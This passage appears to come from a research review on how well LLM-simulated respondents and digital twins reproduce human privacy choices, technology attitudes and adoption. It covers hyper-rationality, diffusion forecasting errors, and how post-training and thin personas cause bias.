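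Frequent or advanced users of AI were the hardest to simulate. For those with little stated concern about privacy, the persona raised accuracy by only one percentage point, to 36.5%. Flemings and Annavaram suspect that the models treat experience with AI as a sign of willingness to share data, though these users may be more guarded. If so, a company that simulated its most active customers would overestimate how much data they would share.

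Flemings and Annavaram also tested two models with prompts based on bounded rationality and privacy calculus. These prompts gave general advice about how people decide, and neither clearly improved predictions of how a particular person would decide. With full personas, the bounded-rationality prompt changed accuracy from 40.3% to 40.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 39.0% to 37.7% for Gemma 4.

A person's earlier privacy decisions are more informative than their general attitudes to privacy. In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) had a model summarise people's past survey answers in a few hundred words and then predict their answers to new questions. In a British survey about smart home assistants, personas based on earlier judgments about sharing data correctly predicted up to 87% of new judgments, compared with 67% for personas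 based on general privacy attitudes.

The two kinds of persona contained different amounts of information, which may explain some of the gap between 87% and 67% that looks like the privacy paradox. Each person had judged similar sharing scenarios in about 144 of the survey's roughly 160 questions, so there were far fewer attitude questions to learn from. Most of the behaviour in these two studies is also self-reported or hypothetical. In the smart assistant survey, people said whether sharing would be acceptable, but nobody observed them sharing anything. The comparison is therefore closer to one between general and specific opinions than to one between attitudes and behaviour.

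The 87% is not directly comparable with the 40% in PrivacySIM either. The smart assistant questions had only two possible answers, because Fawaz and colleagues discarded neutral ones. The model had also seen many similar answers from the same person, whereas PrivacySIM gave the model none.

Fawaz and colleagues compared the people the model predicted best and worst. The predictable ones tended to follow firm rules, such as never sharing biometric data. One unpredictable person was willing to share fingerprints despite seeing a high risk, but refused to share voice prints despite seeing their usefulness. A simulated respondent that reasons consistently from a persona will probably be least accurate for people like this, and the privacy paradox suggests that they are common.

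### Predicting the public's priorities

The order of a group's concerns is easier to simulate. In SP-ABCBench, simulations that scored around 60 on one privacy questionnaire ranked its main topics in the same order as people did, although their answers varied too little. This result and sub-study 14 suggest that a simulation can help a company judge which of several practices is likely to cause the most concern.

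The simulation works best when the answer is obvious. Fawaz and colleagues studied whether people found it acceptable for a smart assistant to share a home's thermostat history with an entertainment app. Of the 54 people who judged this scenario, 47 said no, and the simulation also predicted 47. It was right about 50 of the individuals, but always predicting "no" would have been right about 47. The simulation did worse on whether the assistant could share someone's sleeping hours with a health app, where people have to weigh a real benefit against the intrusion. It was right about 41 of 58 people, and its overall split was off by 25 percentage points.

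The public's choices also change over time. Fawaz and colleagues built personas from what Americans said about their privacy behaviour in 2014 and used them to predict answers to a 2023 survey. The simulated and real answers overlapped by 68%, compared with 78% for personas built from the 2023 survey itself. Personas built from a 2019 survey also reached 78%, so a four-year gap made little difference. Personas built from the attitudes people expressed in 2014 reached 81%. Attitudes may therefore be a safer basis than reported behaviour for forecasting what the public will accept several years later, even if they predict an individual's decisions poorly.

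## Studies of technology attitudes, adoption and spread

A simulation can be wrong about people's attitudes to a technology, what they say they will do, or what they later do. A person can admire electric cars, tell a survey that they will buy one, and still be driving a petrol car five years later. Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history* that surveys of consumers' intentions overestimate adoption, so simulated respondents that matched people's stated intentions perfectly would still forecast too many buyers.

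The best-known claim that simulated people favour technology is about attitudes. Peng and colleagues call their digital twins "pro-technology" because the twins' answers seemed to fit a view of technology as a safe tool under human control. The researchers cite the twins' relaxed view of online advertising, as well as sub-studies on hiring algorithms, digital certificates for luxury goods, and recommendation systems.

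### Hiring algorithms

In sub-study 9, 999 people and their twins each read four job postings. An algorithm screened the applicants in two of them, chosen at random, and human recruiters screened the applicants in the other two. After each posting, respondents rated eight statements from 1 to 7. Two were about the respondent's own prospects ("I would apply" and "I would be hired"), and six were about the hiring process.

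People rated all eight statements 0.07 to 0.59 points lower when an algorithm did the screening. The twins' ratings fell by only 0.03 to 0.09 points. The averages below are calculated from the published estimates.

| | People, human screening | People, algorithm | Twins, human screening | Twins, algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hiring policies are fair and unbiased | 5.03 | 4.73 | 4.61 | 4.57 |
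| The process will identify the top applicants | 5.22 | 4.89 | 4.62 | 4.58 |
| The process suggests a sociable firm | 4.91 | 4.32 | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| I would apply | 3.40 | 3.29 | 3.52 | 3.45 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins were less averse to hiring algorithms than people were. This holds for the difference between their ratings of algorithmic and human screening, but the twins rated algorithmic hiring itself lower than people did on five of the six statements about the process, and about the same on the sixth. They seem less averse only because they were even less favorable toward human recruiters. Their answers are better described as indifferent than enthusiastic, and resemble their weak response to the green energy default.

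The twins expected better outcomes for themselves than people did. Their average rating for "I would be hired" was 4.22, compared with 3.46 for people. The gap was about the same for both kinds of screening, so it is evidence of optimism about outcomes, not about technology.

In the same sub-study, the algorithm's effects on willingness to apply, the chance of being hired and the speed of the process did not differ significantly between twins and people. But people reacted least on these three statements, so a simulation that always predicts almost no effect would also seem accurate here. The estimate for willingness to apply is also imprecise, since the gap between twins and people could plausibly be larger than the human effect.

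An employer that tested the policy on the twins would correctly expect to lose few applications, but it would miss the damage to its image. People thought the firm noticeably less sociable and less fair.

### Digital passports and ideas from AI

A digital passport is an online record attached to a physical product. In sub-study 6, 600 people and their twins chose one of six luxury sweaters, then imagined wearing it on a night out and noticing many other people in the same one. Half also read that a permanent public record showed who owned their sweater. They then estimated its price and rated its status.

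The passport raised people's price estimates by about 28%, from a typical $150 to $193. The twins' estimates rose by about 4%, from $344 to $358, which could easily be chance. The passport made no clear difference to people's ratings on a seven-point scale of status, but it lowered the twins' ratings by about 0.4 points. Peng and colleagues list this sub-study among their examples of a pro-technology lean, but respondents who favoured technology should have valued the passport at least as much as people did.

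The researchers suggest that certification cannot reassure twins as fully as it reassures people. Hyper-rationality is another possible explanation, because a record of who owns a sweater doesn't change the sweater itself. It would also fit the twins' higher price estimates, which were closer to the real sweaters' average price of $532. Neither explanation accounts for the fall in status. Perhaps the twins' answers reflected a view that publishing proof of ownership is vulgar, but the researchers did not test this.

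Sub-study 10 tested whether respondents judge an idea by its source. The ideas were for smartphone apps that help people live more healthily, and came from 200 people and their twins. Another 1,174 people and their twins each rated the creativity of 20 ideas, either all from people or all from twins, on a five-point scale. Only some knew the source. The averages for this sub-study also come from the published estimates.

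| | Source not mentioned | Source stated |
|---|---|---|
| People rating human ideas | 3.20 | 3.21 |
| People rating AI ideas | 3.32 | 3.30 |
| Twins rating human ideas | 3.31 | 3.26 |
| Twins rating AI ideas | 3.21 | 3.18 |

Peng and colleagues report that twins showed "human aversion", rating human ideas lower because they came from humans, but the evidence is thin. Stating the source lowered the twins' ratings of human ideas by 0.05 points, which was only marginally significant, and their ratings of AI ideas by 0.03. Even with the source stated, the twins rated human ideas higher than AI ideas.

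The only statistically significant drop came in a third condition, in which raters knew that the ideas came from either people or AI but not which. Twins in that condition saw no label to react to, though they could have guessed the source from the writing. The claim that people are averse to AI ideas rests on the same condition. When no source was mentioned, people preferred the AI ideas and twins preferred the human ones, so a company that used twins to choose between them would tend to pick the ideas people liked less.

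### Recommendation systems

Sub-study 19 asked people and their twins how they use TikTok and Netflix and what they think of the systems that choose content for them. The analysis covered 234 people for TikTok and 392 for Netflix.

| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Know that TikTok uses past behaviour to recommend content | 90% | 99.6% |
| Rate Netflix content in order to influence later recommendations | 54% | 99.5% |
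| Change how they browse Netflix to avoid unwanted content | 31% | 94% |
| Average number of controls they want over Netflix's recommendations | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Watch or "like" Netflix content just to be polite | 7% | 23% |

Peng and colleagues treat the knowledge and the strategic behaviour as hyper-rationality. A strategic user might skip a song they enjoy so that the service does not fill their feed with similar ones. The wish for control fits their picture of technology as a tool that humans command, but it could equally reflect distrust, since someone happy with an algorithm would have little reason to override it.

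The form of the questions may explain much of this table. Respondents had to tick every answer that applied, and a model that ticks every sensible-sounding option will look informed, strategic and keen on control. The twins selected nearly five controls on average, with very little variation. They also more often ticked that they watched things out of politeness, which neither strategic thinking nor a liking for technology would predict. Separate questions that forced a choice between more control and less effort would give a clearer answer.

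About 51% of the twins said they never use TikTok, while people most often said they use it for a few hours a month or a few hours a week. This large error about behaviour makes the twins seem less enthusiastic about the technology than people are. One possible cause is a stereotype about age, since many of the panel's members are over 50 and the personas contain little about social media. The result for Netflix is unclear, because the twins reported less use than people according to the paper's summary but more according to its discussion.

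Individually, few of these results support the "pro-technology" label. The twins expressed less worry about online advertising and reacted less to hiring algorithms, but did not rate those algorithms highly. They placed no clear extra value on the passport, preferred human ideas to AI ideas and often said they did not use TikTok. Their answers suggest less worry about some technologies, but do not show that they liked technology in general or were more ready to adopt it.

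### Adopting after fewer social signals

People often wait to see whether others use a new product. A person's adoption threshold is the share of others who must adopt it before that person will. *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion* (Feng, Hitz and colleagues, 2025) compared people's thresholds with those of simulated respondents.

The study used two experiments that other researchers had already run on people. In one, 284 people chose between messaging apps that differed in features such as video calls and in the percentage of friends already using them. In the other, 277 people chose between carbon capture policies that differed in aspects such as cost and in the percentage of peers who supported them. Respondents could always choose none of the options. Five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 mini, completed similar tasks using personas based on each participant's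 demographics and, in the policy experiment, political orientation.

From the choices, the researchers estimated how much each respondent valued every feature, including popularity. If the value of a product rises in a straight line with its popularity, the threshold is:

threshold = (value of changing nothing − value of the product apart from its popularity) ÷ weight on popularity

For example, suppose a respondent rates staying put 2 points higher than switching to an app that none of their friends use, and the app would gain 5 points if all their friends used it. The respondent switches once 40% of friends have done so (2 ÷ 5). If the app would gain 8 points instead, the threshold falls to 25%. A respondent can have a low threshold because they like the product or because they follow the crowd, and only liking the product is a favourable attitude to technology.

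All five models had lower thresholds than people in both experiments, at least partly because they followed the crowd. In the policy experiment, popularity was the least important of the six features for people, with 13% of the total weight. Its weight was 24% for DeepSeek, 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 51% for GPT-3.5. GPT-5 mini was the exception, at 12%.

The policy experiment is more informative than the messaging app experiment, because peer support does not make a carbon capture policy work better. A messaging app is more useful when friends have it, so even a perfectly rational respondent would care about its popularity. The models responded to popularity much as they responded to random suggestions in the nudging experiments, and as the twins responded to "likes" on news articles.

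The spread of the thresholds matters as well as the average. Human thresholds clustered near both extremes, so some people adopted almost at once while others resisted nearly any amount of social pressure. Most of the models' thresholds were low, so a simulated population lacks the minority of holdouts who keep a fashion from reaching everyone.

Feng and colleagues then simulated the spread of 36 policies and apps through 18 real social networks. Someone adopted if at least one neighbour had adopted and the share of adopting neighbours was above their threshold. The researchers replaced some of the people with AI agents. When GPT-3.5 agents made up 20% of the network and 1% of the network adopted at the start, policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in a network of people, and apps gained 2.22 times as many users.

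These figures describe a mixed society in which AI agents make some of the decisions, but the researchers also apply them to forecasting. A forecast that relies entirely on simulated respondents is like a network with no people in it. Adoption rose with the proportion of agents, so such a forecast would probably exceed the human result by even more. The size of the error is uncertain because the human thresholds also come from hypothetical choices and GPT-3.5 is an old model.

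### Older adults and a care platform

A much smaller study appears to show the opposite, that simulated people predict adoption well. *From Blueprint to Reality* (Ling, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Chinese adults aged 60 or over whether they would use a digital care platform with health monitoring and fall detection for 30 yuan a month. Twenty simulated respondents, run on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, answered the same question.

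Each respondent considered eight versions of the situation, which varied in whether the neighbours were close or distant, whether the platform was recommended by a trusted health centre or came from an unknown company, and whether the community had a tradition of mutual help. Across the eight versions, the share of people willing to use the platform correlated at 0.974 with the share of simulated respondents willing to use it. Trust mattered most to both groups.

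The correlation shows that the simulation put the situations in nearly the right order, but this was not hard, since most forecasters would guess that older people prefer a platform their health centre recommends. The simulated respondents were more willing than people in favourable situations and less willing in unfavourable ones, so they exaggerated the effect of circumstances rather than favouring technology in general. A forecast based on the simulation would be too high for a trusted supplier and too low for an unknown one.

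Ling and colleagues suggest that the simulated respondents reacted more strongly than people did to differences in income, education and occupation. In the poorest group, gaining trust changed the decision of 16.7% of simulated respondents, compared with 33.3% of the matching people. In the best-off group, it changed the decision of 83.3% of simulated respondents and 66.7% of people. Each of these groups had six respondents, so each gap is a difference of one respondent.

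The researchers then simulated adoption among 200 agents over 25 rounds. With Qwen, about 73% adopted the platform, and giving the poorest group more trust at the start raised this to about 85%. Without the added trust, GPT-4 gave 69% and GLM-4 gave 65%. No human data exist for comparison. The earlier test covered only what people said they would do in a single imagined situation. It found that the simulated respondents overreacted to trust, so the gain from 73% to 85% is probably too large.

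### Reported use in South Korea

Questions about current use avoid the gap between intention and action, although people can still misremember. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* compared simulated answers with a national survey of 8,693 South Koreans. Kim and Cho (2026) gave about 8,000 invented personas, designed to match official population statistics, to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and to EXAONE, a Korean model from LG. The questions covered eight digital services and attitudes to new technology.

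| 2024 | Survey | Gemini | EXAONE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have used generative AI | 13.7% | 39.9% | 37.1% |
| Use short-form video (among users of streaming video) | 69.6% | 29.6% | 57.1% |
| Average across all eight services | 55.9% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Average score for attitudes to new technology, from 1 to 5 | 2.83 | 2.54 | 3.03 |

Across all eight services, Gemini slightly underestimated use and EXAONE slightly overestimated it, although the results for generative AI alone would suggest that both models greatly exaggerate the public's enthusiasm. The models' errors on attitudes also went in opposite directions, so the direction of the bias depends on the model. The attitude scores test the pro-technology claim quite directly because they cover matters such as how useful and easy people find new technology.

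Timing may explain the overestimate of generative AI use. Actual use rose to 31.6% in 2025, and the same simulated answers were only 5 to 7 percentage points above that year's survey figure. The models answered in 2026, and their knowledge or the personas may have reflected a later stage of the technology's spread. The models may also have assumed that a new technology is more common than it is. Kim and Cho cannot separate these explanations. In either case, a simulation of a fast-growing technology can look optimistic simply because it is compared with an older survey.

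The wording of the question may explain some of the error on short-form video. The survey calls it a "short-form OTT service", and in Korea "OTT" suggests subscription streaming such as Netflix. In a separate test, Kim and Cho replaced the term with the names of YouTube Shorts, Instagram Reels and TikTok. Simulated reported use rose from 32% to 77% for Gemini and from 53% to 81% for EXAONE. Kim and Cho didn't test the new wording on people, so they cannot tell how much of the original error the old wording caused.

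Gemini's answers also appeared to reflect a strong stereotype about age. They underestimated the use of streaming video among people in their sixties by 64 percentage points. A company relying on these answers to plan a video service for older Koreans would have concluded that there was almost no market for it. An average over the whole population would have hidden much of this error, as it did for party supporters in the political polls.

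Kim and Cho used real answers from about 2,600 people to correct most of the errors for groups defined by sex and age. The average error fell from 18.3 to 4.9 percentage points for Gemini and from 15.1 to 4.4 for EXAONE. But using the same real answers directly, without simulation, gave a lower error of 3.6 points.

### Predicting which devices people own

The most favourable evidence comes from a study in which models rated devices without playing individual people. Vartanova and colleagues asked 678 American adults in 2022 and 683 in 2025 which of 65 devices their households owned. The 2022 respondents also rated the devices they recognised on whether people in general would find each one useful, enjoyable and easy to use, and whether others would encourage its use. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 later rated all 65 devices on the same questions.

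The researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted the share of people who owned a device from the ratings and the device's age. To test it, they left out one device at a time, fitted the model to the other 64, and predicted ownership of the one left out.

| Information used | Average error in predicted ownership |
|---|---|
| Age of the device only | 14.4 percentage points |
| Age and human ratings | 12.0 |
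| Age and GPT-5.5's ratings | 7.5 |
| Age and Claude Opus 4.7's ratings | 7.1 |

The language models' ratings predicted reported ownership better than people's ratings did. The advantage remained among the 26 best-known devices, each rated by at least 40 people, so it doesn't come only from small human samples.

The language model may still favour technology despite this success, because the method corrects for such a bias. Before fitting the statistical model, the researchers rescaled each rating relative to the ratings of the other devices, so the predictions would be the same if the language model rated every device one point more useful than people do. They then used real ownership data to determine how much weight to give a high rating. A forecaster who took the language model's opinion of a single device at face value would have neither correction.

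The main doubt is leakage, because both models gave their ratings in 2026 and their training data could have included which devices had sold well, though not the unpublished survey results. The question about encouragement from others is the most suspect. The two models agreed with each other on it, but their ratings had almost no relation to people's. Vartanova and colleagues think the models treated it as a question about how widespread a device is, which is close to the outcome being predicted.

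To check for leakage, they compared older and newer versions of each model on 16 recent products. If knowledge of sales affected the ratings, the newer versions should have rated known successes higher and known failures lower than the older versions did. They found no such pattern. The check is reassuring but cannot cover the original 65 devices, because even the older versions' training data included how those had fared.

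The ratings did not help predict changes in device ownership. Between 2022 and 2025, ownership of a typical device changed by about three percentage points. A forecast based only on a device's age and its ownership in 2022 missed the change by 2.56 points on average. Adding ratings from people or either language model gave errors of 2.55 to 2.61 points. Three years may be too short a test, since ownership of most devices barely changed, but there is no evidence yet that the ratings can predict how quickly a technology spreads.

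Vartanova and colleagues have published forecasts of 2027 ownership for 11 products launched in 2025 and 2026, which will provide a harder test. For 1X Neo, a household humanoid robot, the forecast is 1.0% with Claude's ratings and 0.4% with GPT-5.5's. For a pocket detector of food allergens, the forecasts are 1.8% and 3.8%. The two sets of ratings did about equally well on familiar devices, but their forecasts for these two new products differ by more than a factor of two.

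### How a small bias grows in a forecast

The speed at which a technology spreads matters to anyone who has to build a factory or write a regulation. A standard way to forecast it is the model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. It assumes that some people adopt on their own initiative and others because they see that people around them have adopted. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted by time t, the model is:

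rate of new adoption ÷ (1 − F) = p + q × F

The left-hand side is the rate at which the remaining people adopt. The innovation coefficient, p, is the part of that rate that doesn't depend on anyone else. The imitation coefficient, q, measures how strongly it increases as others adopt. Solving the equation gives the share of adopters at any time, and the time at which half have adopted:

F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q ÷ p) × e^(−(p+q)t))

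time to half = ln(2 + q ÷ p) ÷ (p + q)

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody has estimated them from simulated respondents. Suppose the true coefficients for a new device are 0.01 and 0.40 a year, but a forecaster uses 0.02 and 0.50 because the forecast relies on simulated respondents who are slightly too keen on the device and slightly too ready to copy others.

| Years after launch | True share of eventual adopters | Forecast share |
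|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 32.4% |
| 8 | 38.4% | 70.8% |
| 20 | 98.9% | 99.9% |

Half of the eventual adopters have the device after 9.1 years in reality, compared with 6.3 years in the forecast. The error is just over one percentage point in the first year, grows to 32 points in the eighth, and almost vanishes by the twentieth. The bias compounds because each extra early adopter in the forecast persuades others to follow.

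Either error alone would produce much of the combined forecast error. The forecast reaches half of the eventual adopters after 7.4 years if only the innovation coefficient is too high, and after 7.7 years if only the imitation coefficient is too high. Testing whether simulated respondents like a product would catch the first error but miss the second. Feng and colleagues' results suggest that the second is a real danger, since their simulated respondents gave too much weight to popularity whether or not they liked the product.

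The forecaster also has to estimate how many people will ever adopt, often from stated intentions. Suppose 40% of households will eventually buy the device, but the simulation suggests 50%. The forecast then puts ownership after five years at 16.2% of all households (0.50 × 32.4%), while the true figure is 5.7% (0.40 × 14.2%). Three modest errors together make the forecast nearly three times the true figure.

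A company can correct for inflated purchase intentions if it knows what share of the people who said they would buy its earlier products did so. If that share was a third, and 30% of people say they will buy the new device, the company should expect 10% to buy it. This correction accounts for people's overstatement but not for a simulation's own error. If 45% of simulated respondents say they will buy the device, it gives 15% instead of 10%.

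In this example, a company would be slow to discover the mistake from early sales. Vartanova and colleagues point out that partial early data do not determine the shape of an adoption curve. If first-year sales were half the forecast, the company might reasonably blame a late delivery or a weak advertising campaign, and keep building for a market that was years further away than it believed.

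## Experiments on what causes the biases and what reduces them

A company that knows its simulated customers are too keen can lower its forecast, but it has to guess by how much unless it knows the cause. Researchers have proposed four causes of hyper-rationality and optimism: edited training text that makes people look more reasonable than they are, knowledge that a model cannot set aside, post-training towards helpfulness, and personas too weak to change a model's default answers. These causes can act together, and they need different remedies.

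### Edited text

Liu and colleagues suspected that models overrate people's rationality because writers and editors remove mistakes before publication. If so, base models, which have had no post-training, should already show the bias. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports some evidence that they do. Base models reproduce many of the false beliefs and faulty methods typical of people, but usually less often than people do. However, the training text includes Wikipedia and whole books, so base models may make fewer errors simply because that text contains the right answers.

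*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) found that models told to reason aloud as novices were too coherent and too wordy, and that adding context to the prompt made this worse. The paper attributes the coherence to expert solutions in the training text. A direct test would compare two otherwise identical models, one trained on edited writing and the other on unedited drafts and chat. Neither paper reports such a test, so this explanation, though plausible, is largely untested.

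### Knowledge that a model cannot set aside

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a game character who doesn't understand Spanish and overhears two mechanics say, in Spanish, where they have hidden a mirror. The model playing the character receives the sentence and can interpret it. In most of their replies in tests like this, open-weight models used information that their character could not have perceived. Yet most of the models could identify what the character had perceived. Telling a model what a person doesn't know may therefore have little effect, because the model can identify the limit and still produce replies that violate it.

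*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) calls the same fault in simulated pupils "competence leakage". Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured it with a Norwegian reading test that 2,359 pupils aged 8 to 11 had taken. They told six models to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly". The pupils got 68.7% of the answers right, while the models got 95.6% to 98.5%. The newest Google model in the test, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had the highest score and was therefore the least realistic.

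The simulated scores also varied so little that random guessing, which got only 37.8% right, came closer to the spread of the pupils' scores than any model did. This comparison is a little unfair because every simulated pupil had the same one-line persona, so the gap in the average score is stronger evidence.

Balog and Bakken's remedy is to limit the information the model can use. The model first reads the text and extracts a small, fixed number of statements, then must answer from those statements alone, much as a child might remember only part of a story. This significantly narrowed the gap between simulated and real pupils for several models. Simulated pupils with limited memory could still match the average score of real pupils while missing different questions, so the researchers also measure whether the same questions are hard for both.

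*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* proposes a different limit, in which a second model estimates how likely the simulated person is to know a fact and allows the correct answer with that probability. On the question about African countries, which 10% of people answered correctly, a well-calibrated second model would allow the correct answer about one time in ten. The method suits questions of fact but wouldn't help with attitudes, which have no correct answer to withhold.

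### Models before and after post-training

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of base and post-trained models. It gave models transcripts from Psych-201, a collection of hundreds of psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants, and measured how much probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The post-trained models' average disadvantage was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason.

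The disadvantage of post-trained models has grown with each generation of Alibaba's Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models have become better at predicting people. Post-training also makes models more certain of their answers, but this explains at most part of the disadvantage. Greater certainty alone would not change how often a model's most probable answer matches people's, and after post-training it matches less often.

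These results show that post-training moves models away from people, but not in which direction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) provides better evidence on direction. It compared how well base and post-trained models, in 120 pairs, predicted what people did in games and gambles. The table shows how many pairs each kind of model won by predicting better, or the ratio of the two counts.

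| Task | Better predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, persuasion and other games over many rounds | Base | 213 to 22 |
| Games played once | Post-trained | 4.1 to 1 |
| Choices between two gambles | Post-trained | 2.2 to 1 |

Post-trained models also did better in the opening round of the longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions towards what people ought to do. In games played once, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, and so were people's choices, with a correlation of 0.62. Over many rounds, people retaliate and return favours, so the equilibrium predicts their choices poorly. This explanation fits all three results, but post-trained models may also be better at understanding short, formal problems.

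Whether post-training helps depends on the task. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) put 59 economic questions from a Pew survey to three pairs of models. In one task, the model answered as a member of the public, and the researchers added up many answers. In the other, it estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The figures are the share of simulated answers that would have to move to another option to match the real survey.

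| | Answering as people, base | Answering as people, post-trained | Estimating percentages, base | Estimating percentages, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 26% | 46% | 24% | 21% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 28% | 29% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27% | 43% | 22% | 19% |

An even split across the options would have an error of 27%, so the base models simulated people better than the post-trained models did, but still not well. The base models also shrank the differences between groups such as Democrats and Republicans to about 70% of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. The digital twins in the Columbia mega-study, which ran on a post-trained model, exaggerated the political divide over fee regulation by a similar factor.

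Claude Opus 4.6 gave the most accurate estimates, with an error of 14%. A researcher who needs only percentages may therefore do better to ask for them directly than to simulate a crowd. That won't help anyone who needs individual respondents, for example to populate a simulated social network.

Post-trained models tend to overestimate how much people agree, even when used as estimators. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 sets of human data. Post-training improved predictions by up to 40 points on a 100-point scale for questions on which nearly everyone agreed. The improvement shrank steadily as answers became more divided, and post-training made predictions worse on the most divided questions.

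None of these experiments measured optimism directly. The closest evidence comes from *SimBench*, where even the best models, all of them post-trained, often predicted people's answers to questionnaires about manipulating others and believing in conspiracies less accurately than an even split across the answer options. Simulated respondents that cannot admit to scheming would make the public look nicer than it is. But Hu and colleagues did not report base models' results on those questionnaires, so the link to post-training is an inference.

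### Longer reasoning

Step-by-step reasoning moved models' answers about gambles strongly towards expected value, but it has made little difference on broader collections of questions. Hu and colleagues found that giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet room to reason lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5, while more reasoning effort raised o4-mini's from 27.8 to 29.0. In the Stanford study by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 matched 72.4% of people's survey answers at both medium effort and its highest effort setting, although it wrote about 12 times as much at the highest.

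This difference probably arises because a model that reasons for longer can calculate the expected values of two lotteries instead of relying on a hunch, but it has nothing similar to calculate when the question is how much confidence a person has in banks.

### Weak personas

Binz and colleagues also added facts about each participant to the transcripts, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire scores. This barely changed the models' predictions, by between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. However, the transcripts already contained the participant's own choices, so these facts offered less new information than they would in a survey with no record of earlier choices.

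Park and colleagues tested the strength of personas more directly by giving Claude Opus 5.5 a prompt with no information about the person. On 83% of survey questions, all 200 repetitions produced the same answer. The researchers then compared these default answers with those of simulated respondents.

| Persona | Matches the model's default | Matches the real person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 75% | 61% |
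| Interview and earlier survey answers | 64% | 73% |

A simulated respondent built only from demographic facts resembles the model more than the person it represents, but one built from much richer information resembles the person more. Personas with too little detail are therefore one cause of error in simulated surveys, and researchers can reduce that error by collecting more data about each person.

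### The Stanford study

Park and colleagues recruited 1,052 American adults in the summer of 2024. Each spoke for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which followed a script on subjects from childhood to policing and asked its own follow-up questions. The average participant said 6,491 words. Participants then answered the General Social Survey and a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money, and took part in five published experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

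The first version of the study simulated these people with GPT-4o. A rewritten version from November 2026 uses Claude Opus 5.5 and compares five types of persona. On the General Social Survey, personas built from demographic facts were 60.4% accurate, and those built from a paragraph the participants had written about themselves were 59.7% accurate. Earlier survey answers gave 69.3%, interviews gave 69.4%, and combining them gave 72.8%. To prevent the model from copying answers, the researchers left the target questions out of the personas and dropped 27 questions that overlapped with the interview.

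The study also measured eight distortions that earlier research had found in simulated samples.

| Distortion | Demographic persona | Interview and survey | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers, in human standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Distance between simulated and human answer patterns, in steps on the answer scale | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
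| Strength of correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Share of all variation that falls along one dimension | 43% | 24% | 14% | 64% |
| Strength of correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Hyper-rationality in five games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The richer personas closed 46% to 64% of the gap on seven distortions, but simulated experimental effects were still typically almost five times too big. A researcher who used the combined simulation to plan one experiment on how people judge harm would recruit 25 people per group but would need 94 to reliably detect the effect among real people, so the study would probably miss it.

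Three of the authors, including Park, co-founded Simile, the company that sells AI twins of consumers. They designed the study and collected the data before founding Simile, but made the latest revisions afterwards.

### How the hyper-rationality index works

To build the index, Park and colleagues identified the choice in each game that would earn a player the most money, given how the other participants played. That choice is to give nothing in the dictator game, contribute nothing in the public goods game and defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

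In the trust game, one player can send money to a second player. The experimenter triples it, and the second player returns as much as he likes. The second player earns the most by returning nothing. The first player does best on average by sending everything, because second players returned an average of 47% of the tripled amount, or about $1.41 for each dollar sent.

The researchers then calculated how far the simulated average lay beyond the human average in the direction of the best-paying choice, counting any difference in the other direction as zero. The index is the average of these differences over the five choices, as a share of the money available. People score 0.013 instead of zero because the researchers compared people's second round of choices with their first, and small changes toward the best-paying choice raise the score.

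The averages for three of the games show what lies behind the index.

| | Best-paying choice | People | Model with no persona | Demographic persona | Interview and survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, share sent | 100% | 68% | 50% | 54% | 52% |
| Public goods game, share contributed | 0% | 74% | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, share who cooperate | 0% | 64% | 100% | 98% | 70% |

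With the combined persona, the public goods game adds (0.74 − 0.56) ÷ 5, or 0.036, to the index, which is most of the total of 0.043. The trust game adds nothing, because the simulated players sent less than people did and so earned less than they could have. The prisoner's dilemma also adds nothing, because the simulated players cooperated slightly more than people did.

"Hyper-rational" does not describe well players who give up more than half their money in a game where the selfish choice is to keep it all. By the earlier distance measure, their choices were 24% of the way from human behaviour to the best-paying choice in the public goods game, and in the trust game they were further from the best-paying choice than human choices were. A simpler description is that the model tends to split the money in half, and the persona barely changes this.

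The finding that richer personas did not help also depends on counting errors in only one direction. When Park and colleagues counted errors in both directions, the combined persona closed 42% of the gap. Nearly all of this improvement came from the prisoner's dilemma, where the demographic persona made almost every simulated participant cooperate.

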